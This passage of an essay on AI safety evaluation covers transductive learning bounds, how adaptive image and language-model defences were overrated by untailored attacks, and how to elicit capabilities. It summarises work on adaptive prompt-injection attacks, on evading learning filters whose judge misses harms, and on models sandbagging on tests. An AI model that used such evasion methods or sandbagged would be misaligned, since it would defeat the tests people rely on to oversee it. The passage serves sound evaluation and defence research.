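To apply this approach to test-time training, someone would have to prove that $\beta$ is small for the update procedure in question. It might be, since a few small updates might not depend much on any one example. But Cortes and colleagues analysed kernel and graph-based methods, which are much simpler than language models, and found that several widely used algorithms were unstable.

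A learner is unlikely to choose a rule that does badly on the labelled points, so local-complexity bounds consider only the better rules. This can make the error bound shrink in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft (2014), in *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning*, proved the first such bounds for transduction, but these can fail to shrink when one part of the list is much smaller than the other. Yang (2026), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity*, fixed this but introduced an extra logarithmic factor. In September 2026, Yang's *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* removed that factor, so the general bound now has the same form as its inductive counterpart.

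To compare the rates, let $d$ be the VC dimension of a set of rules, meaning the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the thresholds above. Suppose that some rule in the set is right on every point and that $u \ge m \ge d$. Yang shows that any rule in the set that fits all the labelled points has an error of at most order

$$\frac{d\,\log(em/d)}{m}$$

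on the others. This matches the standard inductive bound for the same kind of learner. The best inductive learners do without the logarithm and achieve $d/m$, and Yang's earlier paper reaches that rate in a transductive setting with a randomised learner.

No learner can do much better in the worst case. In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016) prove that for every transductive learner there is a problem on which its average error is at least $(d-1)/(16m)$, provided that $m \le u$. With $d = 101$ and 1,000 labelled points, the bound is about 0.6%. They conclude that, in general, transduction is as hard as induction and seeing the unlabelled inputs doesn't help.

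This doesn't contradict Vapnik's argument, because the worst case includes problems where the inputs contain no clues about the labels. Since seeing the question in advance is not enough, the gains from test-time training must come from structure in real tasks.

The rates also don't translate directly into usable numbers for an evaluator. In Yang's general bound, the term that depends on the confidence level has a constant above 1,700. With 1,000 points in each part and 95% confidence, this term alone is well above 100%. The constant may be an artefact of the proof, but an evaluator with a sample of this size would do much better with the exact count.

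### Arbitrary inputs, with the option to abstain

All the bounds so far require the labelled and unlabelled points to come from the same random split. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop this requirement and let an adversary choose the test inputs, but they also let the learner decline to answer some of them.

The learner first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples from a distribution $P$. Then $n$ test inputs are drawn from $P$, and an adversary that knows everything, including $h$, replaces any number of them with any inputs it chooses. Finally, the learner examines the whole altered batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer.

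The guarantee requires that the learner can abstain and that it receives the test inputs as a batch. If the training data consist of one point repeated many times, they give the learner no information about other inputs, so it has to be able to abstain on them. If the learner judged each input separately, an adversary who found one input it gets wrong could submit that input $n$ times, but a learner that receives the whole batch can detect the repetition.

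The Rejectron algorithm looks for another classifier in the same set that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs where they disagree and searches again, until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch.

To prove that few errors remain, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true rule is in the set. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training data because $h$ fits those data perfectly. If $h$ still made more than $\epsilon n$ errors on the inputs it answered, the true rule would disagree with it on more than $\epsilon n$ of them, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron rejects few of the original test inputs because it never rejects a training example and the original inputs come from the same distribution.

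With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong answers in the altered batch and the share of original inputs that Rejectron would reject are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The guarantee holds for every batch the adversary could choose, but it is weak unless the samples are very large. For a set of rules with VC dimension 10 and 95% confidence, $\epsilon^*$ is 47% with 1,000 training and 1,000 test inputs, and about 2% with a million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a rate of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some sets of rules, so no algorithm can achieve the usual $d/n$ rate for all of them.

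The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on how many of the altered inputs the learner rejects. If the adversary replaces 30% of the batch and $\epsilon^*$ is 2%, the learner may reject up to 32% of the batch. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the size of the whole batch, including rejected inputs, so a learner that rejects 98% of the batch and gets every remaining answer wrong has an error rate of only 2%.

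The true rule must also stay the same between training and testing. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that meaningful learning in the adversarial setting needs some relationship between the training and test labels. If the best rule in the set is wrong on a fraction $\eta$ of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below order $\sqrt{\eta}$. For $\eta = 1\%$, that is around 10%, ignoring constants.

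*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the first abstention guarantees for any set of rules with bounded VC dimension. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy a demonstrator. It also describes a related approach that lets the learner reject the entire test distribution. The closest analogy in safety evaluation would be declining to certify a system for a new use.

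### From learning theory to safety evaluation

When the theory is applied to safety, the rule becomes an AI system, the labels become a grader's verdicts, and errors become harmful answers. The theory carries over exactly in one case, a random audit of answers the system has already given. Suppose a coding assistant answered 2,000 requests last week, and an auditor grades 1,000 randomly chosen answers and finds none harmful. With 95% confidence, at most 4 of the other 1,000 were harmful. This holds even if the assistant changed its weights after every request, because all 2,000 answers already existed when the auditor chose which to grade.

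Most safety evaluations try to predict answers that do not exist yet, which requires further assumptions.

| Inference | Status |
|---|---|
| From a random sample of past answers to the rest of the same log | Proved for any system |
| From test inputs to future inputs drawn independently from the same distribution, for a system that resets | Proved |
| From inputs that evaluators wrote to inputs that users will send | Analogy |
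| From a low average rate to safety on one particular input | Does not follow |
| From random inputs to inputs that an attacker chooses | Does not follow |
| From past answers to future answers, for a system that keeps learning | Does not follow |

The first gap is that safety evaluations don't meet the theorem's assumption of a random split. Evaluators write or collect their test inputs before release, and users send theirs afterwards, so the test set is not a random draw from the two combined. Evaluators may have good reasons to think their inputs are representative, but the conclusion then rests on those reasons and not on the theorem.

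The theorem also requires the verdicts on both parts of the list to be correct and to follow the same standard. This is difficult when checking an answer involves laboratory work, or when adaptation changes the outputs in ways that cause grading errors. For example, automated judges misclassified gibberish as compliance after test-time training.

Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the number of failures. It doesn't identify them, and a mildly rude reply and working instructions for a weapon count equally if the grader labels both as harmful. If a single failure would be unacceptable, random sampling is very inefficient. When a log of 2,000 answers contains exactly one harmful answer, the chance of missing it equals the share of answers left ungraded, so the auditor would have to grade 1,900 of them to rule out even one harmful answer with 95% confidence.

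Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If four of 1,000 requests produce harmful answers, an attacker who finds one of them can send it repeatedly. The adversary in Dughmi's game is weaker because it can't control which point the learner has to predict. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the stronger attacker, but their theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers that can examine a large batch of inputs before answering.

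A chatbot's refusals are only analogous to abstentions. A chatbot refuses because of its training, and no algorithm has compared it with every alternative that fits the data. The closest match to the theory's setting is probably a filter that classifies requests as harmful or harmless and reviews a whole day's traffic at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a daily review of this kind for offensive images. But the VC dimension of a filter built on a large neural network would probably be so high that the formula would give no useful limit.

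Persistent state causes a more basic problem, because the theory assumes that whether an answer is wrong doesn't depend on earlier inputs. Suppose a system with memory answers its first 1,000 requests safely and every later request harmfully. If an evaluator tests it on 1,000 requests chosen at random from 2,000 real ones and then deploys it on the rest, it will make no errors in the test and give 1,000 harmful answers in deployment. For a fixed rule, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 4.

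## How tests built for fixed classifiers misjudged adapting ones

Researchers can predict little from theory about how well an adapting neural network resists attackers, so they have had to measure it. They have done this longest with image classifiers, and many of the early measurements were badly wrong, nearly always because they overstated how well the classifiers resisted attack.

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a truck. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and lets an attacker change each of a pixel's colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Nobody can try every allowed change, so evaluators search for harmful ones and count the images on which the search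 fails. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might succeed on more images.

AutoAttack, a standard set of search programs, became the common test for fixed classifiers. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excluded models that run an optimisation during inference because the standard tests might not be accurate for them. Developers of these models often used such tests anyway and reported large gains.

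### Nine defences, measured again

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine of these models. Seven clean the input by altering each image to undo the attacker's changes, then pass it to a fixed classifier. The other two adapt the model by adjusting its internal activations for each image. The table shows three defences that clean the input and, in the last row, one that adapts the model.

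| What the defence does | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Fixed classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes altered copies of an image get the same label | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Lets internal activations settle into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

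All nine reported figures were too high, and four were more than double the re-measured ones. Five of the defences used a classifier that was already robust, but none improved it and four weakened it. One of those four took 407 times as long per image and lowered robust accuracy from 59.4% to 58.4%. Three of the four lowered it by 2 percentage points or less, so it is safer to conclude that these defences did not help than that they did real harm.

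Some of the errors arose because AutoAttack returns the original image when its search fails. This does no harm when testing a fixed classifier, which has already resisted the search on that image. But some developers ran AutoAttack on the fixed classifier and then gave the resulting images to the adapting one, so many of the supposedly attacked images were unaltered. Tested this way, the defence in the last row scored 60.9%, an apparent gain of 7 points over the fixed classifier. When Croce and colleagues replaced the unaltered images with the search's best failed attempts, the defence scored 52.2%, slightly worse than the fixed classifier.

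The defence that raises the classifier's confidence almost never changes the predicted label, so it rarely corrects a wrong one. It does change the confidence scores that most search programs use to tell whether they are getting closer to fooling the classifier. A search that uses only the predicted label left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defence. Images that fooled the fixed classifier lowered accuracy to 63.7% on both the fixed and defended versions.

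For the noise-removing defence, the original search treated the cleaning process as if it left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues instead followed the real computation for ten steps, averaging over 200 random draws at each, which required 2,000 runs per image. The defended system is 176 times as slow as its classifier alone, so testing one image took as long as about 350,000 ordinary classifications. A defence that needs a lot of computation to run also needs a lot to test properly, which makes shortcuts tempting.

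Some of the original papers contained warning signs. In one, a single-step attack often did more damage than one that searched over many steps. In two others, attacks designed for the defence did no better than generic ones. A more thorough or better-informed search should not do worse, so these results suggested that the search was failing. Croce and colleagues recommend testing the fixed classifier alongside the full system and always trying an attack built for the particular defence. They still consider adaptation promising despite their results.

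### A defender that moves last

Other defences retrain the classifier on the test images themselves, which makes them transductive learners. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the contest as a game:

1. The defender trains a model $F$ on labelled data $D$.
2. The attacker knows $F$, $D$ and the adaptation rule $\Gamma$. It takes a batch of labelled test images and changes each one within the agreed limit, which gives $V'$.
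3. The defender receives the changed images without their labels, $U'$, and produces an adapted model $\Gamma(F, D, U')$.
4. A referee scores the adapted model on $V'$.

If $L$ is the error rate, the attacker wants to find

$$\max_{V'} L\big(\Gamma(F,D,U'),\,V'\big),$$

whereas against a fixed model it would want $\max_{V'} L(F, V')$. The changed images appear twice in the first expression because they are both the questions and the material the model learns from. (The same is true when a language model trains on a harmful request before answering it, as in the experiments of Antonelli and colleagues.) An evaluator who solves the problem for the fixed model and gives the resulting images to the adapting one gets an error rate that the attacker could achieve, but not necessarily the highest. The defence therefore looks at least as robust as it is, and often much more so.

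The setting of Goldwasser and colleagues is a one-round version of this game in which the attacker can change the images without limit. Over several rounds, the result also depends on rules that earlier work often left unclear:

- **Order of moves.** If the defender adapts first, the attacker can study the finished model. If the attacker moves first, it has to anticipate a model that doesn't exist yet.
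- **Private randomness.** A defender that draws random numbers after the attacker's move produces a model that the attacker can't reproduce exactly, even if it knows the rule.
- **Leaked state.** A defender may keep its updated model from one round to the next, and the attacker may or may not be able to see it.
- **Order of the data.** An attacker may have to pass on batches as they arrive, or may be able to collect many images and send them in the most damaging order.

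In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues chose rules that favour the defender: private randomness, no leaked state and batches in their natural order. Most of the reported gains still disappeared. A defence called DENT adjusts a few of the classifier's parameters to make its predictions more confident, and restores the original weights before each batch. When tested with AutoAttack, DENT appeared to improve seven robust classifiers by 21 to 27 percentage points. Under the strongest attack on each classifier, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. When the attacker could also choose the order of the data, DENT failed completely.

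AutoAttack gave inflated scores when Chen and colleagues ran it on the whole adapting system. For one classifier, DENT scored 80.1% this way but only 61.7% on attack images computed against the fixed classifier, and 58.4% under the strongest attack. Attacking the complete system can therefore measure the worst case only if the attack's search works on that system. When the inputs are a random sample, an evaluator can still test a system that resets without looking inside it.

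Another defence, RMC, retrains its model on the stored examples most similar to the incoming image, much as some language models train on retrieved passages. It then carries the updated model into the next round. One of its developers' tests attacked the model from the previous round, which RMC had already replaced by the time it classified the image. With an ordinary classifier, RMC scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 8.0% under an attack that took the adaptation into account. With a robust classifier, its score fell from 77.9% to 39.6%, below the 44.3% that the classifier scored without RMC.

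Repeatedly attacking the current model and letting it adapt can fail, because each batch of attack inputs is designed to defeat the previous model, not the one that results from adapting to that batch. Chen and colleagues instead looked for a single batch that would defeat all the versions they had seen so far. They compared the methods on a defence that trains a new model for each batch, using a technique for transferring models between datasets. Its robust accuracy was 66.6% under AutoAttack, 54.0% when they attacked only the latest model each time and 5.5% when they attacked all the versions together.

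One kind of adaptation did improve robustness. After receiving each batch, the defender trained a new robust model from scratch with fresh random numbers. The attacker trained ten such models and looked for images that would fool them all, but many of those images did not fool the defender's new model. Robust accuracy rose from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 gain of 9 points is a third of the 27 that AutoAttack would have shown. It may shrink further, because the attacks on the retrained model were new, while those on the fixed model were well established. The defence also requires a computationally heavy training run for every batch.

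The result has some theoretical support. An earlier version of this work, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), proves that in some cases learning from the test inputs gives useful robustness that is impossible without it.

### The same errors in later work

Re-measured figures can also be too high. DiffPure, a well-known defence, uses an image generator to clean its inputs. According to *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure's developers reported a robust accuracy of 71.29%, a 2023 method reduced the figure to 51.13%, and a further improvement in testing reduced it to 45.83%.

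The most extreme recent case is CLIPure, published in 2025, which cleans each image through a series of optimisation steps. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that the scores of its two versions fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to zero when the search followed those steps. By default, the software library PyTorch treats the result of each inner step as a constant, so the search doesn't account for how changing the image would change the cleaning. Changing one setting in the code corrects this.

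*TARO* proposes its own defence, whose scores also depend on the test. One version scored 88.3% in the main test, which only approximates the cleaning process, and 71.1% in a test that followed the full process. The second test used only 128 images, but a 17-point difference is too large to be mainly chance.

Some developers deliberately leave the adaptation out of the test. *R-TPT* (2025) and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) present defences for CLIP, a public model that connects images with text, and test them on images designed to fool undefended CLIP. They argue that real attackers can download CLIP but won't know which defence a company has added. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) makes the same assumption in its main results and puts an attack on the full defence in an appendix. The assumption may be true of some attackers, but the resulting score does not show what would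 happen once someone learned how the defence works.

### What carries over to language models

The logic of the game applies to any system that adapts. If the search doesn't model the adaptation rule, a low failure rate may only show that the search couldn't track the system's changes. The error may be much larger or smaller for language models. Image tests have a precise limit on what an attacker can change and a known correct label for every image. Tests of language models usually have neither, so evaluators have to decide which attacks to allow and rely on a judge to recognise harmful answers.

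Even fixed defences can look much stronger than they are when tested with attacks not designed for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 language-model defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller comparison for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Averaged over several defences, the success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with standard attacks to 41.8% with tailored ones on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model. The tailored attacks used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so these rates probably overstate success on the full benchmark.

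Leaked state matters for language models too, since longer reasoning can make a model easier to attack if the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured resistance to prompt injection as they raised the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model's resistance, judged by its final answers, rose from about 35% to 75%. Another model's resistance, judged by its reasoning alone, fell from about 90% to below 20%. The researchers caution that an injected instruction in the reasoning doesn't always cause harm. But hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because a model that calls tools while it reasons can act on such an instruction before it answers.

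Some newer defences for language models learn from the attacks they encounter. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that stores descriptions of attacks, each paired with a similar but harmless request. They froze this memory for their main tests to compare the filter fairly with fixed ones, and noted that the freeze was "a property of this evaluation rather than of the system". They then switched learning back on and sent the filter 12 streams of requests containing types of attack it had not seen. Its score, which rewards both blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, improved on 11 of the streams, by up to 32.2 points.

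Here the frozen test underestimated the system, the opposite of what happened with the image classifiers. But the learning relied on a supply of matched harmful and harmless requests, which a deployed filter might not have. Choi and colleagues also generated the attacks against the model the filter protects, not against the filter itself, so the test didn't measure how the filter would perform against someone trying to evade it.

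*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a learning system as it would run. Its agent starts with an empty memory and keeps its weights fixed. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a rule against it, which the agent may see in later tasks. The attackers sent requests to the running system and revised them based on its replies. One such attack succeeded 7.8% of the time against an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 50% without a defence and 35.2% with the best alternative defence. The advantage over the best alternative was much smaller with GLM-5.2 (8.5% against 10.1%) and Kimi K3 (10.5% against 13.9%).

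The attackers in this test could learn from the system's replies, but their queries were limited and they did not use knowledge of how the system writes its rules. An attacker who knew the procedure might look for harmful behaviour that the judge misses, since the system learns nothing from failures it doesn't detect. In these experiments, the judge and the agent were the same underlying model, so they may well have failed to recognise some of the same harms.

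## How hard an evaluator should try to draw out a capability

In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent that had to build simulations passed 1 of 48 runs with a limit of 115,000 output tokens and 32 of 62 with a limit of 230,000. An evaluator who tested only the smaller limit would have reported a success rate of 2%. Under that limit, the agent used up its tokens before it wrote anything. In a control batch, the instructions mentioned the smaller limit but the software enforced the larger one, and the agent passed all four runs, so the enforced limit made the difference.

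Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do, and its successes are more conclusive than its failures. A single success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, and the evaluator can read the transcript to rule out a leaked answer or a grading mistake. If the model fails a hundred times, the evaluator learns only that this procedure rarely works with the given tools and number of tokens. The failed transcripts don't show what would have happened with a better tool or ten times the tokens.

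In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber rating on its own scale. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Irregular, a firm that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model left most medium and hard challenges unsolved but found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software. Those successes are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, however many other challenges the model failed.

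### What an inability claim assumes

Developers often want to argue that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, expects that early arguments against the risk of AI sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Let $E$ be the set of procedures that a misuser could use, and $\tau$ the highest success rate that the developer considers acceptable. The developer then claims that

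$$\max_{e \in E}\, \Pr(\text{success} \mid e) \le \tau.$$

A test measures the success rate for one procedure, $e_0$. To support the claim with this test, the developer has to assume that $e_0$ is nearly as good as the best procedure in $E$, which includes any procedures people invent while the model is still available.

The developer also has to assume that the test tasks are no harder than the real task. A model that fails an easier version of a dangerous task will probably fail the real version too, but the developer learns very little if the model fails a harder version.

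Finally, the model has to try. A model that refuses a task, or sandbags (deliberately does badly on a test), can score zero just like a model that lacks the capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to use a method that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored.

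Reading the failed runs makes these assumptions easier to judge. METR publishes guidelines on eliciting a model's full potential. According to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, the evaluator first makes a basic effort, then checks whether more work could easily fix the remaining failures. If an agent finds the right exploit but sends it in the wrong format, someone could probably fix that in an afternoon, so it would be reckless to count the run as evidence of inability. A run in which the agent never finds a promising target is stronger evidence of inability. Making this distinction also helps evaluators avoid assuming that the agent could have succeeded in every failed run, and METR (2024) wrote its example protocol partly to avoid being overly conservative.

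### Attempts, tokens and feedback

The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues counted how many submissions within a run it took to get 90% of the total gain from resubmitting. Three were enough on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. TerminalBench took 5 when the model found out whether each answer was correct and 14 when it didn't.

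Comparing one attempt with several also shows whether a model fails at random or keeps failing the same tasks. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's blog post that relays OpenAI's figures. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 96% within four independent attempts. So most of its failures must have come from tasks that it rarely or never solves this way, and a fifth attempt would probably add little. An evaluator would do better to change the method for those tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, which leaves almost nothing more to elicit on this benchmark.

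With a fixed total budget, more attempts leave fewer tokens for each. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, ten runs began to beat one on HealthBench at a total of about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro only at 23 to 30 million. An evaluator who divides a modest budget among many coding runs may therefore give each one too few tokens.

Evaluators can get results for small budgets from runs at a large budget, with little extra work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes tests of security agents with a spending limit in dollars that the agents don't know about. As with tokens, one set of runs at the highest limit gives the whole capability curve. But an agent that knows its budget is small may pace itself, in which case cutting off a long run understates what it could do with the smaller budget. In the power-electronics experiments, an agent that received a notice about its remaining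 tokens used it to stop in time.

The most disputed choice is whether to tell a model if its answer is correct, because results obtained with this feedback may overstate what real users achieve. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic where code, formal proofs or tools can check an answer, so the objection is much stronger for a biological protocol than for a software exploit.

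When it is unclear what a misuser could check, it is sensible to test with and without feedback and report both results. The result without feedback is still somewhat optimistic, because someone has to recognise the best answer the model submitted. But a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a language model can choose that answer well enough to recover much of the difference on some benchmarks.

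### Tools and training

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple setup for every task and regard their results as a conservative lower bound on capability. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The difference matters when an evaluator claims that a model can't do something, because someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one good scaffold and can copy it from somebody else.

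Deciding whether to train the model on the dangerous task is harder. Training may teach the model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. This matters for judging what the original model could do, but not for judging what a misuser could do if they can train the model too. OpenAI accordingly gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model whose weights it will release. If users can reach a model only through a company's servers and can't fine-tune it, the version without this training is closer to what they get. Someone who stole the weights could still fine-tune the model.

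As the experiments on test-time training showed, a few training steps can reveal a lot of capability, but a good search with a frozen model sometimes reveals more. Failure after training is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure without training, but it is not proof.

### Matching the misuser's resources

The most natural rule is to set the budget at what a plausible misuser would spend. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets show what well-resourced actors could do, while results at low budgets show how accessible a capability is to everyone else.

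An evaluator can use published costs to work out what this rule requires. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on one of UK AISI's simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a criminal group with $10,000 to spend on a single network could pay for 117 runs. An evaluator who makes 10 runs, as AISI did with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, spends $850.

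Suppose that each run has a 2% chance of success and that the runs are independent. The evaluator has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while the criminals have a 91% chance of at least one. If the evaluator also spent $10,000, its chance of missing the capability would fall to 9%.

Even that would not justify a confident claim that the criminals will fail. To be 95% confident that their chance of success is below 10%, the evaluator needs

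$$n > 117 \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 3{,}330$$

runs without a success, at a cost of about $283,000. That is 28 times what the criminals would spend, for one network and one procedure.

Evaluators can improve on this calculation by looking at partial progress, since the calculation treats a run that stalls at the first step the same as one that fails at the last. If a model never gets past step 8 of 32 in ten runs, a 2% chance of finishing looks much too high, but estimating the actual chance requires assumptions about how the steps depend on each other.

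A company training frontier models can also easily afford tests with high token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model. Time may be a tighter limit than money, since some runs take days and developers release models quickly. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

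The cost objection is stronger for biology, where a realistic test may need laboratory work and human volunteers. OpenAI starts with automated tests and reserves expensive studies, which it calls deep dives, for cases where its safety advisers want more evidence. This is reasonable only if the automated tests are more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous capability. If their token budgets are too small, they may miss one, and the model may never get a deep dive.

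### Spending until the curve flattens

Evaluators often have to guess a misuser's resources. With AISI's proposed "minimum informative budgets", they instead check whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget grows.

Sometimes a model's success rate does level off as its token budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares two models, one of which regularly ran into its token limits. When the evaluators simulated a wide range of budgets, larger ones barely improved that model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Running into the limits would normally suggest that they were too low, but this model was probably using up its tokens without making progress.

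The obvious objection is that an evaluator could always try a larger budget. In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A curve like that doesn't flatten until the model runs out of tasks it can solve, but each further gain takes twice as much additional budget as the previous one. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that a recent model made new progress with up to a billion tokens.

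The objection is correct, but an evaluator doesn't need to test the largest possible budget. A claim about what criminals with $10,000 could do only has to hold for budgets up to $10,000, plus a margin. If the score is still rising when the money for testing runs out, the evaluator can report the slope. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if the trend continued, the score at 200 million would be about 41%. The extrapolation could be wrong, but it is a better guide than the 30% score to what someone determined to misuse the model could achieve.

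Irregular has suggested looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall at first as the budget per run grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests stopping at the lowest point. That budget is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be much too small to support a claim that a system lacks a capability. Suppose runs that cost $1 succeed 5% of the time and runs that cost $10 succeed 30%. The smaller budget costs less per success ($20 against $33), but runs with the larger budget succeed six times as often.

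### Leaving a margin for later

A test at release also has to account for the months that follow, when tokens get cheaper and people find better ways to use the model. METR has outlined research on how large a "safety margin" evaluators should add for these later improvements.

The price component alone can be large. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, performed about as well on its cyber tasks as the best models from four months earlier. The Decoder reported two cost comparisons, each on tasks that both models solved reliably. The cost per task fell from about $15 with Opus 4.6 to $6 with GLM-5.2, a factor of 2.5, and from $12.50 with Opus 4.5 to 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a factor of 45. Even with the smaller drop, the money that paid for the criminals' 117 attempts would pay for about 290.

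Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's even assuming the same price per token, so token prices explain only part of the difference in cost.

The size of the margin should depend on how soon the developer can act on a new test. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can test it again in six months and add safeguards or withdraw it, so the margin only has to last until that test. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, and the margin has to cover every later method and price. I don't expect any fixed multiple to be enough in that case.

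These rules work best together. The test should cover a budget equal to the misuser's resources multiplied by the margin. An evaluator can reasonably stop short of that budget if the curve has flattened and the failed runs show problems that more tokens wouldn't fix.

### What developers promise and what they publish

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies say that they intend to test in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full capabilities, and say when and how often they will test. The details vary a lot between policies.

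OpenAI's framework is more specific about elicitation. The company aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract, and regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It reassesses its tests as elicitation techniques improve. It must also run new tests when it enables fine-tuning, releases weights or adds significant features that make earlier reports out of date, and when a minor update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. But the section on measuring capabilities doesn't specify how many attempts, tokens or dollars to use, so two evaluators could follow it and get very different scores.

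This framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its original policy committed it to pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the matching safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. A mistaken claim that a model lacked a capability could therefore have decided whether development continued. In the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

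Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It promises significant effort to investigate the case for risk, but the main text of its policy has no rule on inference compute or fine-tuned variants. The lack of a rule lets Anthropic use better methods as they appear, but makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a test was thorough enough.

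METR described a group of policies in early 2025, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's framework, as focused on testing before public deployment.

Developers' published results are less consistent than their promises. AISI observed in March 2026 that some organisations reported their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but this was not yet standard practice. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are fairly informative because they give results for one and four attempts and, according to noze, come from tests without the product's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for an earlier model, warns that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Readers who want to measure a model's improvement between two cards therefore have to check which version each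 score describes.

### Testing before internal use

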